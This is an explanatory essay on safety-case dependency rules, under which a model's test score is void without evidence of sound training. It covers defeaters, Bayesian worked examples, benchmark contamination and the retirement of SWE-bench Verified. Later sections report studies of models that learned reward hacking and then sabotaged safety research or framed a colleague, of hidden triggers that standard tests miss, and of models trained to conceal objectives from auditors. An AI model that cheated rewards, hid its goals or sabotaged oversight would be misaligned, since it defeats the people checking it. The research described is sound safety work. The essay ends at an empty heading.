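# Dependency rules between safety evaluations: when a performance score should be void without evidence of sound training

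## What is a dependency rule between evaluations?

Under a dependency rule between evaluations, one piece of evidence about a system counts only if an assessor has accepted another piece. In machine learning, this usually means that a test score counts only if the assessor has accepted a record of how the developers made the model.

Suppose a car maker wants a program that detects pedestrians in camera images so that a car can brake for them. The program must find at least 93% of pedestrians, and a supplier delivers one that finds 97% in its test. But nobody can say how the supplier trained it. The training images are gone, nobody logged when or why training stopped, and nobody can rule out that the test images were among the training images. If they were, the detector may have memorised the answers. Under a dependency rule, the car maker may not yet cite the 97% as a reason either to fit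 the detector or to reject it.

### Training, testing and convergence

A detector of this kind is a model, a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an image into an answer. A training program runs the model on example images, computes the loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse) and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce it. The objective is the quantity that training optimizes, usually the loss over all the examples. Developers pick it as a stand-in for what they want, and it can be a poor one. If the objective counts every missed pedestrian equally and children are rare in the images, training puts little pressure on the model to learn to detect children.

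*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the full safety documentation for a detector like this one, which brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The team trained its model of about 7.5 million parameters from scratch in 10 passes over the images. They required 93% accuracy within 80 metres and measured 95.9% on their internal test images.

Training has converged when continuing it no longer changes the chosen measure of performance by more than a stated amount. Without a stated amount, a claim that a model has converged is only an impression. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) includes a sample log entry in which the developers stopped once the loss had stayed within a small tolerance for 10 iterations. Training for ten passes over the images doesn't by itself show that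 a model has converged. A flat loss can also mislead, because the loss in deep networks sometimes stays level for a long time and then drops again.

A model can converge on the wrong data, so convergence alone doesn't make training sound. Sound training uses the intended data and objective, optimises the model adequately, and neither exposes the model to the later test nor rewards it for looking good on that test.

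The usual protection against exposure is a held-out test set, which consists of examples that the developers keep out of training and out of every choice they make during development. Borg and colleagues trained on simulated images of two men and one woman, and held out images of a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final check, which engineers from a different company ran. No child had appeared in any pedestrian image the developers worked with. A benchmark is a test with fixed tasks and scoring that many developers run, so that outsiders can compare models. It may no longer be held out, because its questions can end up in training data once they circulate online.

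### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers who must show that a dangerous machine is acceptable often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

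Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems, divide a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim asserts something about the system. Evidence is factual material such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence is enough for the claim. Large claims are usually too vague for a test to settle, so the writer breaks them into smaller ones until evidence can bear on each directly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two claims below it are that the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

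For the detector, the top claim might be that the car brakes in time for pedestrians. Below it would come the claim that the detector finds at least 93% of them in the conditions where the car will drive, and the 97% is evidence for that. Between the score and the claim lies an assumption that easily goes unwritten, namely that the test images played no part in training. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call an assumption of this type a side claim. They point out that some claims make no sense until a side claim holds, in the way that x/y has no value unless y differs from zero. The detector's score is in that position. Without the side claim, the 97% could measure perception, memory or any mixture of the two. (Safety engineers call a doubt like this an undercutting defeater: a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, without being a reason to think the claim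 false.)

### The three parts of the rule

A dependency rule makes the side claim a condition for counting the score. It has three parts. The upstream evidence concerns how the system was made. For the detector, this is the training log, the list of training images and anything else showing that training was sound. The downstream score is the result of a test on the finished or partly finished model, here the 97%. The gate is the check on whether the upstream evidence is good enough for the downstream score to count.

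Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives a worked example from structural engineering. Tan analysed a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing, with software that divides the beam into a mesh of small elements and computes the stress in each. The rule, set before the run, required the stress to stay below the metal's limit and the computed stress to change by no more than 5% between the medium mesh and the fine one.

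The highest relevant stress was 246.5 megapascals against a limit of 469, a ratio of 0.526. But the medium mesh had given 182.6, a difference of 25.9%, which exceeded the 5% tolerance. The stress was still rising as the mesh was refined, so it was unclear where it would settle. The evaluation program therefore returned "not converged" instead of a pass. Tan referred the matter to engineering judgement and recorded that this outcome established neither structural failure nor structural safety. The same program did pass the beam on buckling, where the safety factor was about 4.8 against a required 1.5 and had settled to within 1%. Tan's example concerns the convergence of a mesh, not the training of a model, but it has the same structure. The comparison of meshes is the upstream evidence, the 5% tolerance is the gate, and the stress ratio is the downstream score.

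It matters that Tan set the tolerance first, because the run exposed a stress peak in a corner of the beam that the rule did not cover. An engineer free to adjust the rule afterwards could have excluded that corner and reported a pass. Other gates use numerical thresholds in the same way. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026), a method for judging what a model's internal signals do, allows an assessor to reach a decision only if more than 80% of the required evidence is present, and strength elsewhere cannot make up for a shortfall.

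### Four things that can happen to a score

If the detector has a good training record, its score of 97% supports the claim that it finds at least 93% of pedestrians. A score of 80% with the same record would count against the claim. If the record is patchy, the assessor might discount the 97%, keeping it as evidence but giving it less weight, and ask for more road trials to compensate. If there is no record and a dependency rule applies, the 97% is void, which means nobody may use it to support the claim and it is neither a pass nor a fail.

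The rule matters mostly for good scores. If the detector had found only 40% of pedestrians, most people would worry without seeing the training log.

A void score is different from a failed one, though the two are easy to confuse because both stop the car maker from going ahead. A failed score shows that the detector isn't good enough, so the supplier has to improve the model. A score is void when the evidence behind it is inadequate, and the detector may still be excellent. In that case the supplier can look for the missing records, or let someone run the detector on new images that it cannot have seen, which would at least address the worry about memorised answers.

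Some assurance schemes explicitly separate being unable to evaluate a system from finding that it performs poorly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has four ratings. The lowest means the assessors had inadequate access to perform the evaluation, and a separate rating covers falling short of baseline industry expectations. If one stage of the system's life gets the access rating, the whole system gets it, however well the other stages did. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal not yet tested in practice, sorts claims into supported, refuted, unresolved and not applicable. A claim goes back to unresolved if its supporting evidence becomes invalid. These labels apply to claims rather than scores, but if a void score was the only evidence for a claim, that claim is unresolved.

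*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) counts a missing or invalid output as having missed every fault it should have found, because dropping such outputs can make the miss rate look too low. If one of two outputs is invalid, for example, dropping it gives a miss rate of 0.0, while counting it as a miss gives 0.5. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instead excludes a test item from its statistics if the language model fails a prerequisite, such as getting the original question right, because a consistency score on that item would mean little.

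Leaving a result out makes sense when the number would be meaningless, and counting it as a failure makes sense when the party under test controls what goes missing. The detector's supplier controls its own records, so it must not benefit from withholding them and receiving a void score. Srivastava prevents this by forbidding full deployment while any claim tied to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

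### Order, joint requirements and averages

Three other arrangements look like dependency rules and treat the missing record quite differently.

A dependency rule differs from a fixed order of work. A car maker's procedure might require an assessor to review the supplier's training log and then run the test. The assessor looks for the log, notes that there isn't one, runs the test and records a score of 97%. The assessor has followed the order, but the score didn't depend on the log. Under a dependency rule, the score wouldn't count without a complete log, but the log could usually arrive after the test. If the supplier found it a month later, the 97% could count from that day.

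Under a joint requirement, a detector needs both a score of at least 93% and an acceptable training record. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) writes such a condition as a formula for releasing software built around AI agents. A release goes ahead only if every mandatory check passes and the quality score reaches its threshold, so missing evidence blocks it however high the quality. For a single release decision, a dependency rule gives the same refusal. The two rules differ in how people may use the score afterwards. If the detector reaches 93% without an acceptable training record, a joint requirement still lets the supplier truthfully tell the next customer that it passed the performance test, whereas a dependency rule voids the score and leaves the supplier with no pass to report.

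Averaging is the most lenient method. Suppose the car maker gives the test 90% of the marks and the training record 10%. The detector with no record then scores 87.3, which many buyers would consider a good result. The compliance engine in *AspisAI* (2026) works roughly this way, but with equal weights. It treats missing evidence as an unmet condition and reports the fraction of conditions met, so a system that meets nine of ten is rated partially compliant at 0.9. The report still shows the gap, but the gap doesn't affect how anyone reads the other nine conditions. *Interlock* (2026), which grades software agents on long tasks, instead multiplies the credit for each criterion by the credit for the criteria it depends on. This respects the dependency, but a failed prerequisite reduces the credit to zero, which counts as a fail.

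| Arrangement | What the missing record does | What becomes of the 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Nothing, once the assessor has looked for it | Stands in full |
| Joint requirement | Blocks release as an unmet demand | Stands as a demand met |
| Average | Lowers the total | Stands, and offsets the gap |
| Dependency rule | Keeps the gate shut | Void until an assessor accepts a record |

### Written rules and implied ones

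Explicit voiding rules are common in some fields, such as computational engineering and laboratory testing, but rare in documents about AI safety. A few recent proposals come close. For instance, *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) grades assurance frameworks on 22 yes-or-no questions and adds "coupling constraints", so that a framework cannot claim continuous auditing without continuous data. More often, the dependency is implicit in the structure of the argument, and the reader has to infer it.

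Hawkins and colleagues, for example, imply a dependency rule without stating it. They require developers to keep a log of how they created the model and to keep the internal test data out of its creation. Their pattern for the safety argument uses the test results and the development process together to support one claim, as a joint requirement would. They don't say that a test result no longer counts if the log is missing. But they also require a justification that the results are sufficient, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one without records showing that the test data stayed out of training.

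Bloomfield and colleagues come closer to a dependency rule. They move the questions about data, staff, process and tools into a separate part of the case, so that the argument about a sensor's performance can proceed "given suitable process, algorithm, data". If the separate part fails, the performance argument loses that premise, but no rule in the templates makes the score void.

Safety cases for the most advanced AI models often include less evidence from development. Feakins and colleagues criticize these cases for mostly justifying a finished model at the point of deployment, on the ground that the developer's tests found nothing wrong, and for covering development only thinly. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes failed to crash. A case built only on tests of the finished model contains no upstream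 evidence for a gate to check.

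## Why does training matter if the model passed the test?

An obvious objection to voiding the 97% is that the assessor already has the detector's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and can test them without knowing how they were produced. Training affects the detector's behaviour only through these weights. Given the same images, two detectors with identical weights will detect the same pedestrians, even if one supplier kept perfect training records and the other kept none.

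The premise is correct, but having the weights does not tell the assessor what the detector does with every image. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, explain that one piece of information makes another irrelevant only if the assessor knows the first exactly. In their example, an assessor who knew the exact probability that a safety system would fail when needed, and whether its specification was correct, would learn nothing more about the likely test results from a formal verification. An assessor who knew only that the probability was above one in a thousand might still learn something. For the detector, exact knowledge would be a list of its outputs for every image it could receive. A test supplies a few thousand of those outputs, and the training history helps the assessor estimate the rest.

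If the first supplier can show that its detector never saw the test images, then neither that detector nor an exact copy can have memorised them. The good record then counts for both, so the two identical detectors are not a counterexample.

### From a sample to every road

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, state a safety claim for a pedestrian detector: for every input that meets certain assumptions, the output must meet certain guarantees. A test checks only a sample of those inputs, so the sample has to represent the rest and be capable of exposing faults. They also ask for separate arguments that the training process and the training data were good enough.

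One pedestrian-detection network shows why a score may not be enough. Masking the lower half of the pedestrians it had detected reduced how often one internal feature was active from about 85% of cases to 5%. A score on the whole test set wouldn't have shown how much the network relied on legs. Test images also tend to share the biases of the training images. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) calls the step from measurements to actual performance a "leap of faith" and argues that pass rates alone are typically insufficient because failures aren't spread evenly over the inputs.

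How far a result extends can depend heavily on what the assessor knows about development. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give figures for airliners, where a critical failure may happen no more than about once in a billion hours. If all anyone knows about a system is that it ran for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* is about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take around 115,000 years. But if evidence from development makes the engineers 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. The test is the same in both cases. (They are discussing conventional software, whose engineers understand nearly everything about how it works, so the factor of ten doesn't simply carry over to a neural network.)

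A defender of the objection could answer that a better test would solve the problem. Suppose the assessor photographs 1,000 pedestrians after training has ended, choosing them at random from the roads where the car will drive. If the detector finds 97% of them, the margin of error is about one percentage point, however the supplier trained it. The training history then matters much less for the claim that the detector finds at least 93% of pedestrians on those roads. But the test is less useful for failures too rare to appear among 1,000 pedestrians, or for roads and seasons outside the sample. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the mix of situations that an automated car will meet. Many benchmark scores also don't come from a fresh random sample like this one.

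### Three kinds of defeater

Unsound training gives the assessor a reason to doubt the argument from the score to the claim. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock calls an argument defeasible if new information can force someone to give up its conclusion but not its premises. For example, someone who has seen only white swans can reasonably conclude that all swans are white. A black swan refutes that conclusion, even though the earlier swans were white. Pollock calls this kind of information a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion is false.

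In an example of an undercutting defeater from *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994), an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. The observer then learns that red lamps are shining on it. The lamps are no reason to think that the object is some other colour, but it would look red under them whether or not it was red, so its appearance no longer supports the belief.

Pollock thought that these two kinds were enough. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, brought them into the study of assurance cases (the wider family to which safety cases belong) and added a third from the work of Henry Prakken. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence itself. All three can arise for the detector:

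| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim that the detector finds at least 93% of pedestrians | On new images from the same roads it finds 80% |
| Undermining | The evidence | The supplier ran the test on a different version |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The test images were among the training images |

Unsound training usually undercuts a test score, which means it removes the reason to trust the score without showing that the model is bad. If the test images leaked into the training data, even a bad detector could score 97%, just as a white object looks red under red lamps.

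Some training faults are partly rebutters. For example, if the supplier used no night images and the car will drive at night, the training data are a reason to expect poor performance. A fault's label also depends on how the assessor words the evidence. A leak of the test images undercuts the argument if the evidence is "97% on these images", but it undermines the evidence if the wording is "97% on images the detector had never seen", because the leak makes that statement false.

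Specialists also distinguish undermining from undercutting in different ways. Goodenough and colleagues treat test results from the wrong version of a system as undermined. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case in which engineers had checked their method for judging test results only against an earlier version, and they call the flaw undercutting. The label matters little here, because either way the claim is left without support and could still be true.

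In Pollock's theory, a defeasible reason creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, which lasts until someone finds a defeater. A missing training log isn't by itself a reason to think that training was unsound, so the 97% score would still stand. A dependency rule reverses the presumption, so the score doesn't count until someone has ruled out unsound training.

Goodenough and colleagues come closer to this with eliminative induction, Francis Bacon's idea that confidence in a claim grows as people rule out reasons to doubt it. They imagine a program with four blocks of code and a type of error that shows up whenever the faulty block runs. One successful test that runs three of the blocks removes three of the four doubts, which they write as 3/4 but warn against reading as 75%. A claim at 0/4 has no support yet, but nobody has disproved it. BlackBerry QNX used eliminative induction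 for the 2018 safety certification of its operating system.

Counting doubts doesn't show how much each one matters, and for that the assessor needs probabilities.

### How much a pass is worth

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a detector is adequate if it finds at least 93% of pedestrians where the car will drive. Before the test, the assessor gives it a 0.5 chance of being adequate, whether or not its training was sound. An adequate detector passes with probability 0.95. An inadequate one passes with probability 0.10 if training was sound, and 0.90 if it was unsound, for instance because the test images had leaked into the training data.

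Let *p* be the belief in adequacy before the test, *a* the chance that an adequate detector passes and *b* the chance that an inadequate one does. Bayes' rule gives the belief after a pass:

P(adequate | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With sound training this is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05) = 0.905. With unsound training it is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45) = 0.514, hardly more than the 0.5 the assessor started with.

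The assessor usually isn't sure whether the training was sound. If there is a 70% chance that it was, an inadequate detector passes with probability 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.34, and the probability that the detector is adequate after a pass is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.17) = 0.736.

The likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*, measures how well a pass separates adequate detectors from inadequate ones. A ratio of 1 means the result provides no evidence either way. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this way of weighing evidence to the wartime codebreaking of Turing and Good.

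| Training | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in adequacy after a pass | Belief in adequacy after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9.5 | 0.905 | 0.053 |
| Unsound | 1.06 | 0.514 | 0.333 |
| 70% likely to be sound | 2.79 | 0.736 | 0.070 |

In this example, unsound training is a pure undercutter, meaning it weakens the evidence from a pass without itself being evidence that the detector is poor. Learning about it before the test leaves the belief that the detector is good at 0.5. Learning about it after a pass lowers that belief from 0.736 almost to 0.5, whereas a rebutter, which is direct evidence against the detector, could lower it well below 0.5. A fail still counts somewhat against the detector even if training was unsound, because a detector that fails despite a leak is probably a poor one.

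The pass also changes what the assessor should believe about the training. A soundly trained detector passes with probability 0.525, the average of 0.95 and 0.10. An unsoundly trained one passes with probability 0.925. So:

P(sound | pass) = (0.70 × 0.525) / (0.70 × 0.525 + 0.30 × 0.925) = 0.57

In an example with 2,000 detectors, 1,400 had sound training and 600 did not. Of the 1,400 with sound training, 735 pass the test (665 adequate and 70 inadequate). Of the other 600, 555 pass (285 adequate and 270 inadequate). Of the 1,290 that pass, 950 (73.6%) are adequate, but only 735 (57%) had sound training.

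At least for faults that inflate scores, a good score therefore makes it less likely that training went well, so a supplier can't use the score as evidence of sound training. Averaging 0.905 and 0.514 with the original weights of 70% and 30% is also a mistake. The result, 0.787, is too high because those weights don't account for the evidence about training that the pass provides.

Unlike a leak, a fault that only makes a detector worse is a reason to expect less of the detector, but it doesn't spoil the test. Suppose the supplier stopped training too early, so that only 20% of such detectors are adequate, but nothing leaked and inadequate ones still pass with probability 0.10. Detectors stopped early then pass with probability 0.27 overall, and a pass raises the belief that training was sound from 0.70 to 0.82. An adequate detector is still 9.5 times as likely to pass as an inadequate one.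 Rules that ask only for proof of convergence therefore address the less serious fault, because on these assumptions a leak does far more damage to a score than stopping early.

In safety engineering, Littlewood and Wright found that adding a second, entirely supportive argument can sometimes lower overall confidence in a safety claim. Goodenough and colleagues explain that this could happen if the second argument casts doubt on part of the first. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether it happens with real experts and systems.

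Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, do a similar calculation for ordinary software. In their model, an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the method for judging the results may itself be faulty. They then allow testing only when assessors are highly confident that the specification is testable, which reduces the 33% to 13%. The probability that a passing system is correct rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, because they assumed from the start that the system was very probably correct. They describe their numbers as "plucked from the air" and think the relationships between them matter more.

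Most of the effect comes from assuming that a leak raises an inadequate detector's chance of passing from 0.10 to 0.90. If a leak raised it only to 0.30, the belief that the detector is adequate would be 0.76 after a pass, even with training known to be unsound. Experiments are needed to measure the gap for real models. Whether a belief of 0.736 should count at all is a policy decision.

### When training history is irrelevant

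A dependency rule has no force when the training history could not change what the test results show. The simplest case is exhaustive testing. A controller that reads 16 on/off switches has 65,536 possible inputs, and if it keeps no memory of earlier ones, an engineer can try them all. In the four-block program of Goodenough and colleagues, once every block has run successfully, by definition none of them contains an error of that type, so no undercutter is possible for that step. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* that the notation that grew out of this work marks such steps "Is OK". Other doubts remain, such as whether the engineer tested the right version or overlooked a fifth block. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for a camera, because the number of possible greyscale images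 of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 24,000 digits.

Formal proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Pollock notes that nobody can reject the conclusion of a deductive argument without rejecting a premise. If an engineer proves from the weights that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input, a leaked test set or a missing log doesn't undermine that proof. But the proof covers only the property that the engineer wrote down. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones as saying that mathematics can show that a program satisfies its specification, but not that the specification is useful. This seriously limits what can be proved about the detector, because nobody has a complete formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Burton thinks that proving the safety condition for all inputs won't be practical for realistic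 systems.

Training history is also irrelevant to a claim about the tested items alone. "The detector found 97% of the pedestrians in these 2,000 images" is true even if the detector memorised the images. The car maker can't do much with that claim, but other buyers might. A museum marking the pedestrians in 10,000 old street photographs can use the detector's results without asking how the supplier trained it, if museum staff check every photograph.

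## Have models with good scores turned out to be badly trained?

Yes, though in most documented cases researchers caused the fault on purpose to see whether tests would reveal it. The main exception is benchmark questions leaking into training data, which has happened with commercial models.

### Fifty models with one score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times, using the same code and photographs each time. They changed only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values of the weights. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the models scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

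The team then ran stress tests, which check a model under deliberately changed conditions. On heavily pixelated copies of the test photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its value on the ordinary test. A model's rank on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated one.

The same thing happened with language. The team trained 100 versions of a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and every version scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The correlation between a version's predictions and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

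D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They illustrate this with an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. For instance, β = 0.5 with D = 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does β = 0.4 with D = 10. But in the standard epidemic model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 23% with the first pair and about 40% with the second.

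Nothing went wrong in any of the 50 training runs. They all used the intended data and objective, and none included the test photographs. All 50 models would have passed a check of their training records. The experiment shows how much a score fails to measure about a model, but it supports more testing rather than a dependency rule.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend roughly the same approach, testing a model for each behaviour that the application requires. This takes many tests, because a model's result on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another. They also treat a stress-test result as applying only to the trained model that was tested, not to the training procedure. The supplier of the pedestrian detector would therefore have to repeat the stress tests after retraining it with a new seed, even if the new version also scored 97%.

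### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is a training fault, unlike underspecification. It occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, leak into the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. A developer who collects text from the web may pick up the benchmark's own files, or a blog post that works through the answers. Question-and-answer collections for later stages of training may include benchmark items, and some developers add them deliberately to raise their scores. Searching the training data for exact matches misses paraphrases. Restricting access to the benchmark is only a partial fix because, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, the questions can still arrive through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

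The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. Each task describes a real problem in an open-source Python program, and hidden tests check the model's fix. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the benchmark to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, which treated software engineering ability as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

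OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a contamination check in which GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the answer to each task and had 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

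The benchmark also had flawed tasks, which made the first problem worse. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required something that was not in the task description. For example, one task required a parameter named "edit_only". A good programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have failed this task, but GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning trace shows that it recalled the parameter from a release of the software.

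How much contamination raised the scores is harder to establish. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but gives no figure. It also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best score over six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory may not explain all 31. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites controlled experiments from 2025 in which even limited contamination inflated scores significantly, and more so for larger models. There is therefore good evidence that contamination raises scores, but the earlier example's 0.90 chance that an inadequate model passes after a leak is still a guess.

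Outsiders usually can't determine whether a particular model with a good score was badly trained. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably across all types of contamination and access and all training stages. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) audited several models and concluded that similar scores can differ substantially in credibility. It recommends publishing a credibility audit alongside the score, which amounts to discounting the score rather than voiding it.

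OpenAI went further and dropped the benchmark for every model, including any whose developer could have shown clean training data, so it wasn't applying a dependency rule. In a safety policy that treats high scores as a warning, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while tests that reject correct work make it look safer.

### Models that learned to cheat

A training run can also reward the wrong behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning the score without doing the task. For example, if the scoring program runs tests on the model's code, the model may get full marks by making the code exit before any test runs. Developers also sometimes reward things by accident, including what a model writes in its reasoning trace.

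MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studied the consequences in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told models about such tricks, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks where the tricks worked, taken from Anthropic's real training process. The models learned to cheat, and they also behaved worse in areas unrelated to coding tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases like this, where a narrow fault in training leads to broad bad behaviour.

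Anthropic's team then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts, rewarding the kinds of answers that people prefer. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bad behaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests but remained at up to 70% of its earlier rate on some agentic tests, where a model carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a code editor. An assessor who ran only the chat tests would have passed these models.

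Two groups have since repeated the experiment on open models, with mixed results. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that honest solutions failed. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time, and misalignment rose along with the cheating. Misalignment did not rise in the other runs. In one of the misalignment tests, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules.

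*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found a less consistent effect. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment varied a great deal. Two runs of one small model, differing only in seed, framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials, while the largest model tested showed little increase when its prompt described the tricks. Finding that a model learned to cheat in training is therefore a reason for suspicion, but doesn't establish that the model is misaligned more broadly.

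Jose and Stastny also found that good results partway through training can be a poor guide to how a model will respond to the rest of it. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that later cheating would then do less damage. The model seemed to absorb the idea, endorsing it when asked directly and holding to it in debates. But after the reinforcement learning stage, models trained this way were more misaligned than those that had never seen the documents.

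Dubiński and colleagues investigated why standard tests miss faults like these. They trained GPT-4o on harmless chat mixed in different proportions with code that contained hidden security holes. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to standard test questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, which resembled the insecure training data, 25% of the answers were misaligned.

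In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An evaluator who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to test for this, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that searching through all possible triggers is practical.

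These were small experiments with deliberately bad data, and the remaining effect is sometimes tiny. After further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in only 0.41% of cases, even with the Python template. But *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that reward hacking in 1% of the examples in an earlier training stage was enough for it to resurface during reinforcement learning. Such a small share could easily go unnoticed if the training record names the data sources but includes no inspection of their contents.

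### Looking for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find a fault that a model had learned to conceal. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes the set-up and rebuilds the model on Llama 3.3 70B. The first stage of training used invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The documents claimed, for instance, that reward models give higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Later stages taught the model to exploit these quirks and to hide that it was doing so.

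Four human teams investigated the original model, and three found the hidden objective. With one model and four teams, it is hard to separate the effect of a team's access from the effects of skill and luck. Later experiments give a better idea of how much different kinds of access help.

In the replication, an automated interrogator almost never got the model to admit its objective after the model had been trained to conceal it. Marks and colleagues had some success with less direct methods. Having the model write the user's next message revealed something about its quirks in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of the assistant's odd behaviour did so in 11.4%. Both methods essentially failed on the replica.

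Examining the replica's internals was more productive. One feature became active both when the model added a film recommendation or a needless decimal and when it processed the training documents that described these habits. An auditor would need the weights to find the feature and the documents to make that connection. The team didn't run a new audit, so it is unknown whether this would have led anyone to the objective.

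Access to the weights alone has helped less. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia, in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat. The best tool, which gave the model many fragments of plain text to continue, raised this to 58.0% and didn't need the weights. Every tool that read or altered the model's internals did worse than this one, and one reduced success to 22.3%. *How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise found that internal tools helped with some planted biases and hurt with others.

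None of these tools gave the investigator the training data, but some of the best ones seem to have worked by recovering traces of it. One planted behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, rarely showed up in ordinary chat. When the investigator had the model write user messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, much like the users in its training data. The investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the version of the model. Real hidden faults may be harder to find than these planted behaviours, because the researchers planted each one with narrow, explicit training.

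### Would better tests have been enough?

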